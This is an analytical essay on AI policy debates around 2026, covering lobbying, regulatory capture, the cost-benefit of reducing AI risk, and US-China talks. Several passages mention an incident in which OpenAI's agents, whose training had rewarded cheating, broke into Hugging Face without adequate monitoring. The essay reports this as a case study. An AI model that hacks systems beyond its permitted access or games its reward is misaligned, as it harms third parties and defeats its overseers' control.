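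Bengio has an interest in the matter too, since he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. His letter invites readers to join organisations such as LawZero. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but he wrote that it lacked time and people. Unlike many appeals to conscience, the letter offers employees another place to work. But he too is relying on a careful group to build advanced AI, though one with no shareholders.

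### What the companies spend on politics

Meta, the leading opponent of a joint slowdown, spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each, up from about $1.8 million and $0.7 million in 2024. These figures come from the reports companies must file with Congress, which list the subjects they lobbied on but don't divide the money among them. Meta also lobbies on privacy, children's safety and tax, so the reports don't show how much it spent on AI.

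Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups state their goals. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. It said it raised $125 million that year, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman and his wife. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

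Brockman's case shows how hard it is to infer motives from donations. He helped pay for a campaign against the sponsor of a state safety law, and in November 2026 he signed a call for limits on superintelligence. He may have always wanted national rules and disliked state ones, which is Leading the Future's public position, or he may have wanted few rules of any kind until his own company's agents broke into Hugging Face. All these figures come from before the leaders' change of course in September, so his next donations will be better evidence than his old ones.

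Anthropic's gift went to candidates who would restrict its own business, which is some evidence that the company means what it says. But $20 million was less than a thousandth of the $30 billion it raised from investors that month, and a company can profit from rules that its smaller rivals find harder to meet. A two-month delay in training a new model is stronger evidence because it probably costs Anthropic much more than its political donations have, though it doesn't show whether the law the company wants would be a good one.

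## Could regulation do more harm than good?

Safety rules can cause deaths. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany began closing its nuclear power stations and burned more coal in their place. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Opponents of AI regulation fear that governments frightened by a vivid danger will make a similar mistake and give up benefits that are harder to see. Most of their arguments apply much more to licensing and limits on the pace of AI development than to the disclosure laws that exist today.

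### Is AI a normal technology?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that advocates overstate the danger. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society over decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They expect the change to come in stages, which Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates with an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

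New technologies usually spread slowly. Electricity did little to raise factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this slow spread gives society time to build resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover. They would rather help hospitals fix their software and have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA than restrict who can build powerful models. A restriction fails once someone leaks the weights or finds a cheaper way to train a model, but screening DNA orders makes an attack harder whether or not the attacker uses AI.

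In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the forecasting group AI Futures Project replied that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, not the most cautious ones. It pointed out that hospitals were slow to buy prediction software, yet one study found 76% of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without waiting for their institutions to adopt it. AI companies adopt new models fastest, and recursive self-improvement would happen inside those companies.

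The attack on Hugging Face supports this reply. Most of the agents ran on a research model that no customer had ever used, so slow adoption gave no protection. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept the point in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They write that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

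But Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents support part of their view. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, which gave society a chance to react. According to *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026), security researchers similarly called the attack noisy, old-school and stoppable in July. Kapoor and Narayanan now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how AI companies manage themselves. They expect extra money to achieve more if spent on control (limiting and monitoring agents) than on alignment.

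This leaves less disagreement than there was in 2025. The two men support transparency rules, audits and whistleblower protection, and mainly object to limits on what companies may release. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) sets a higher bar for rules that act before anyone has demonstrated the harm, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. A release licence fits the first description, and it fits the second because it restricts the developer for harm done by criminals who misuse the model. The second description fits a licence for training and internal testing much less well, because the developer may be directly responsible for the harm. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and no outside criminal was involved.

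Resilience is worth having under any view of AI, and many advocates of regulation want it too. But using it to replace regulation would rely on governments to build it, which they have mostly neglected to do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit this and attribute it to the number of agencies, legislators and local bodies that would have to work together.

Narayanan also told a conference of AI researchers in July that the whole framework was correct unless something like recursive self-improvement caused a sudden break (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). In November he and Kapoor helped found a nonprofit whose work will include measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that in their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had written. Resilience,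 liability and better security might do most of what a licensing agency could do, at a lower cost, if AI takes over AI research slowly, but hospitals will not have fixed their software in time if it happens within a year or two.

### Acting early and acting late

In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, people have built their lives and businesses around it, and changing it is expensive. American scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, two years after it went on sale, but the United States didn't ban it for ordinary cars until 1996.

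Regulating early can fail too. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their use and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add duties for them. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because it feared a flood of fake news articles. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. A law written that year would probably have covered fake articles but not AI agents that can hack computer systems.

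The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe differs slightly from Collingridge's. Collingridge assumed that governments would learn what they needed to know if they waited. With AI, the evidence may always be out of date, because companies build a stronger model while researchers study the current one, as happened with Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons. A government that waits for conclusive data could therefore still lack it when the harm occurs.

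One solution is to pass laws that produce evidence, such as the disclosure laws that Amodei supported first. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build up expertise and institutions now so that they can act quickly later. It assumes that AI might transform society within ten years and that nobody knows how. Hiring experts is a cheap precaution even if that assumption is wrong.

Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, wants laws to include sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, and funding for research on whether the rule works. His example is a proposal in Utah and Washington to remind users of companion chatbots, as often as every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Nobody knows whether the reminders would help, and people might learn to ignore more important warnings.

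The argument against regulating before understanding the risks is strong against laws that specify technical details, but weak against laws that ask companies to report what they find. Licensing falls in between, because a regulator that judges a company's safety case doesn't have to predict every danger in advance but can still demand the wrong evidence for years. Some mistaken rules are worth accepting, provided they expire, because legislators can repeal a bad law but nobody can recall a stolen model or an engineered virus.

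### What is a 1% risk worth?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. American officials value a life at around $10 million when they decide, for example, whether to build a safer road junction. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's US output per head (about $86,000 in 2024). If the risk is spread over 20 years, that comes to $5,000 a person each year.

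Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most versions of his full model, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if people care nothing about future generations. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

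The amount worth spending falls quickly if regulation works badly. A law that removed a fifth of the 1% risk would be worth $20,000 a person, compared with $100,000 for removing all of it. Klement on Investing's *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investor's summary of Jones's results, gives the best level of spending as 5.9% of GDP if it removes 20% of the risk. In Jones's central case, where spending removes half the risk, the best level is about four times what the United States spends on defence.

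Delay can also kill people. About 3.1 million Americans die each year, or 0.9% of the population. At $10 million a life, preventing all of those deaths would be worth $90,000 a person each year, so a one-year delay to medical advances that prevent a tenth of them costs $9,000. The table uses these invented cases:

| What the rule does | Gain per person from lower AI risk | Loss per person from medical delay | Result |
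|---|---|---|---|
| Removes all of a 1% risk, with no delay | $100,000 | $0 | +$100,000 |
| Removes a fifth of it, with no delay | $20,000 | $0 | +$20,000 |
| Removes a fifth, and delays by one year advances that prevent a tenth of deaths | $20,000 | $9,000 | +$11,000 |
| Removes a fifth, and delays by two years advances that prevent a quarter of deaths | $20,000 | $45,000 | −$25,000 |

The last row is a problem for advocates, since it describes a well-meant law that causes more deaths than it prevents. That result depends on counting every death equally, but most people who die of disease are old, while an AI catastrophe would kill people of all ages. If the patients saved would have had a quarter as many years left as the average American, the loss in the last row falls to about $11,000, and the law is worth having.

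Slowing frontier AI development also doesn't have to slow medical progress. Researchers could keep using existing models, and specialised medical systems would mostly fall outside the rules. Amodei notes that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the approval process, and he expects AI to overload that process unless agencies reform it. Cutting a year from approval could save as many lives as would be lost by delaying AI for a year.

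In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024), Jones asked how much danger people should accept in return for becoming richer. In the simplest version, AI makes income grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society decides how long to run it, then switches it off and keeps the income it has reached. It should carry on only while:

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

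The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. The left-hand side starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on how quickly money loses its appeal:

| Each doubling of income adds | Years to run AI | Income at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much satisfaction as the last | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
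| Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Two people who agree about the danger and the growth could therefore disagree about whether to stop after two years or after 40. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because they would then die sooner without it. However, the model offers a choice between dangerous AI and life without it, while regulation is mostly about timing. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of pausing to work on safety. It also lets the economy grow without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

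The 2025 Knight Institute essay rejects this method. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so a figure like 1% is only somebody's opinion. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also stressed the huge uncertainty about the numbers in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, but thought missing data was no reason to abandon an important question.

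The critics are right that these calculations can't set a budget. If the true risk is 0.01%, removing a fifth of it is worth $200 a person, or $10 a year for 20 years. Across all Americans, that comes to $3.4 billion a year, which is 340 times the 2024 budget of the US AI Safety Institute. So even a sceptic's estimate of the risk would justify funding a capable regulator, though not a long delay to anything valuable.

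### Would regulation protect the biggest companies?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and then bend it to their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. US airlines are a famous case. From 1938 a federal board decided which airlines could fly which routes. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled services and approved none.

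After Congress ended the board's control over routes and fares in 1978, new airlines appeared and fares fell. A separate agency continued to license aircraft and pilots for safety, and flying became steadily safer. The worst damage had come from officials' power to decide how many competitors the market needed. An AI regulator wouldn't need that power if it had to license every developer that met the safety standard.

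Medicine is a harder case for advocates, who often cite it as a model. In the early 1960s, the American official Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies in other countries. Congress then required proof that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that this requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other researchers replied that the number had begun falling before the law changed, so it is uncertain how much of the decline the law caused.

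Even fair rules can favour large companies, because much of the cost of complying is the same for companies of any size. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with $30 billion in revenue spends 0.03% of it, and one with $500 million spends 2%. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied Europe's 2018 privacy law, which covers firms of every size. They found that websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15%, and the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated.

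The American laws on frontier AI avoid much of this by imposing their full duties only on developers with over $500 million in revenue. Frazier reports that start-ups don't believe such exemptions spare them. They could be right, since a large developer may pass its obligations on to business customers through contracts. But nobody has yet measured the effect on small AI companies, and California's law would be a good one to study first.

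Open-weight models are a bigger difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the 2026 Knight essay that these models match the best closed ones within months, so release limits will achieve little unless governments eventually restrict open-weight models as well. Restricting them would take powerful tools away from researchers and small firms. It would also leave everyone relying on a few companies' models, so one flaw could affect thousands of products. Computer worms spread so widely in the early 2000s partly because so many machines ran Windows.

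How much a law would restrict open models depends on where it sets its threshold for training computation. Training a model takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each fragment of text. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's, but three times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

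A model's size is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Bengio and colleagues found that 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open-source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. These specialised tools are usually far smaller than frontier models, so a law based on computing power doesn't cover them. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that open models running on ordinary consumer hardware will eventually pose the same risks as today's frontier models, unless someone intervenes.

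A reasonable compromise would require developers to test a highly capable model before publishing its weights and leave other models alone. However, advocates have no good answer to foreign models. An American licence can't stop anyone from downloading a model that a Chinese company has already published, so protection against those models has to come mostly from resilience.

Critics also worry that officials would use a licensing law against people they dislike. In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The restrictions later ended, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a recent warning.

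The warning is fair, but the Pentagon acted without any AI licensing law, using powers that Congress had written for other purposes. A narrow law could leave officials less freedom than they have now. Amodei would let the government block models only over four specified dangers, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Whether those protections could stop a determined president would depend on the courts.

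### Will China wait?

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins," according to *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026). If he is right, rules that slow American companies would let China win, though this assumes that China is racing without rules of its own.

China regulates some parts of AI more strictly than the United States does. It assesses chatbots before their release and has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. It has no general AI law, but on 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned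 that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay has no legal force, and none of these measures limits how fast Chinese companies can improve their models.

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the Trump administration and China agreed on regular talks about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control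 of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

Any agreement to slow down would need inspections, as arms control shows. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's sites, and they destroyed 2,692 missiles in under four years. Inspectors could check large AI training runs far more easily than AI research. No government has built an inspection system for either, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

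Even without an agreement, the United States can slow Chinese AI development by restricting chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. Such a delay would give American companies more time for safety work, but the restrictions also give China less reason to cooperate.

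How much harm a short delay would do depends on what winning the AI race means. RAND describes five races, including one to adopt AI across the economy and one to manage its risks. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* said that having the best model matters less if armies and companies take years to put it to use. Narayanan, who thinks AI spreads slowly, called talk of a "Manhattan Project" for AI "deeply misguided" in the Capitalisn't episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI With Arvind Narayanan*.

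If AI is a normal technology and adoption decides the race with China, the United States is unlikely to lose by spending six months testing its best models. The objection that such a delay would let China win is strongest for someone who thinks recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a huge one, and who also trusts American companies to manage that process safely.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

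Since the pause letter of 2023, critics have accused safety advocates of distracting the public. Sinha wrote in September 2026 that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the discussion of AI that month, as they seem to do about once a year. On this view, time legislators spend on rogue superintelligence leaves them less for biased hiring software or surveillance, and companies welcome the change of subject.

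Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract the public from the harm AI does now. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports their three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern.

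This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, though it doesn't show whether one issue crowds out another in parliaments and newsrooms, where time is limited. California's governor signed SB 53 and the law on companion chatbots within two weeks of each other in 2025, so one didn't prevent the other. Europe postponed its rules on hiring and credit decisions but not those for general-purpose models, which is the pattern the critics fear. But industry pressure and unfinished technical standards explain the postponement better than fear of extinction does.

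A newer version of the complaint is that the language of AI safety could shift blame away from companies. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are investigating the Hugging Face attack. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that calling the agents "rogue" could help OpenAI defend itself, because it draws attention to the model's behaviour and away from the managers who decided how to run the tests. Advocates do use this language, and it can mislead. OpenAI was responsible for both the training that rewarded cheating and the lack of monitoring.

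However, a company can be responsible for an agent it failed to understand, just as a chemical company is responsible for a reaction it didn't foresee. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from defending themselves in civil cases by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.
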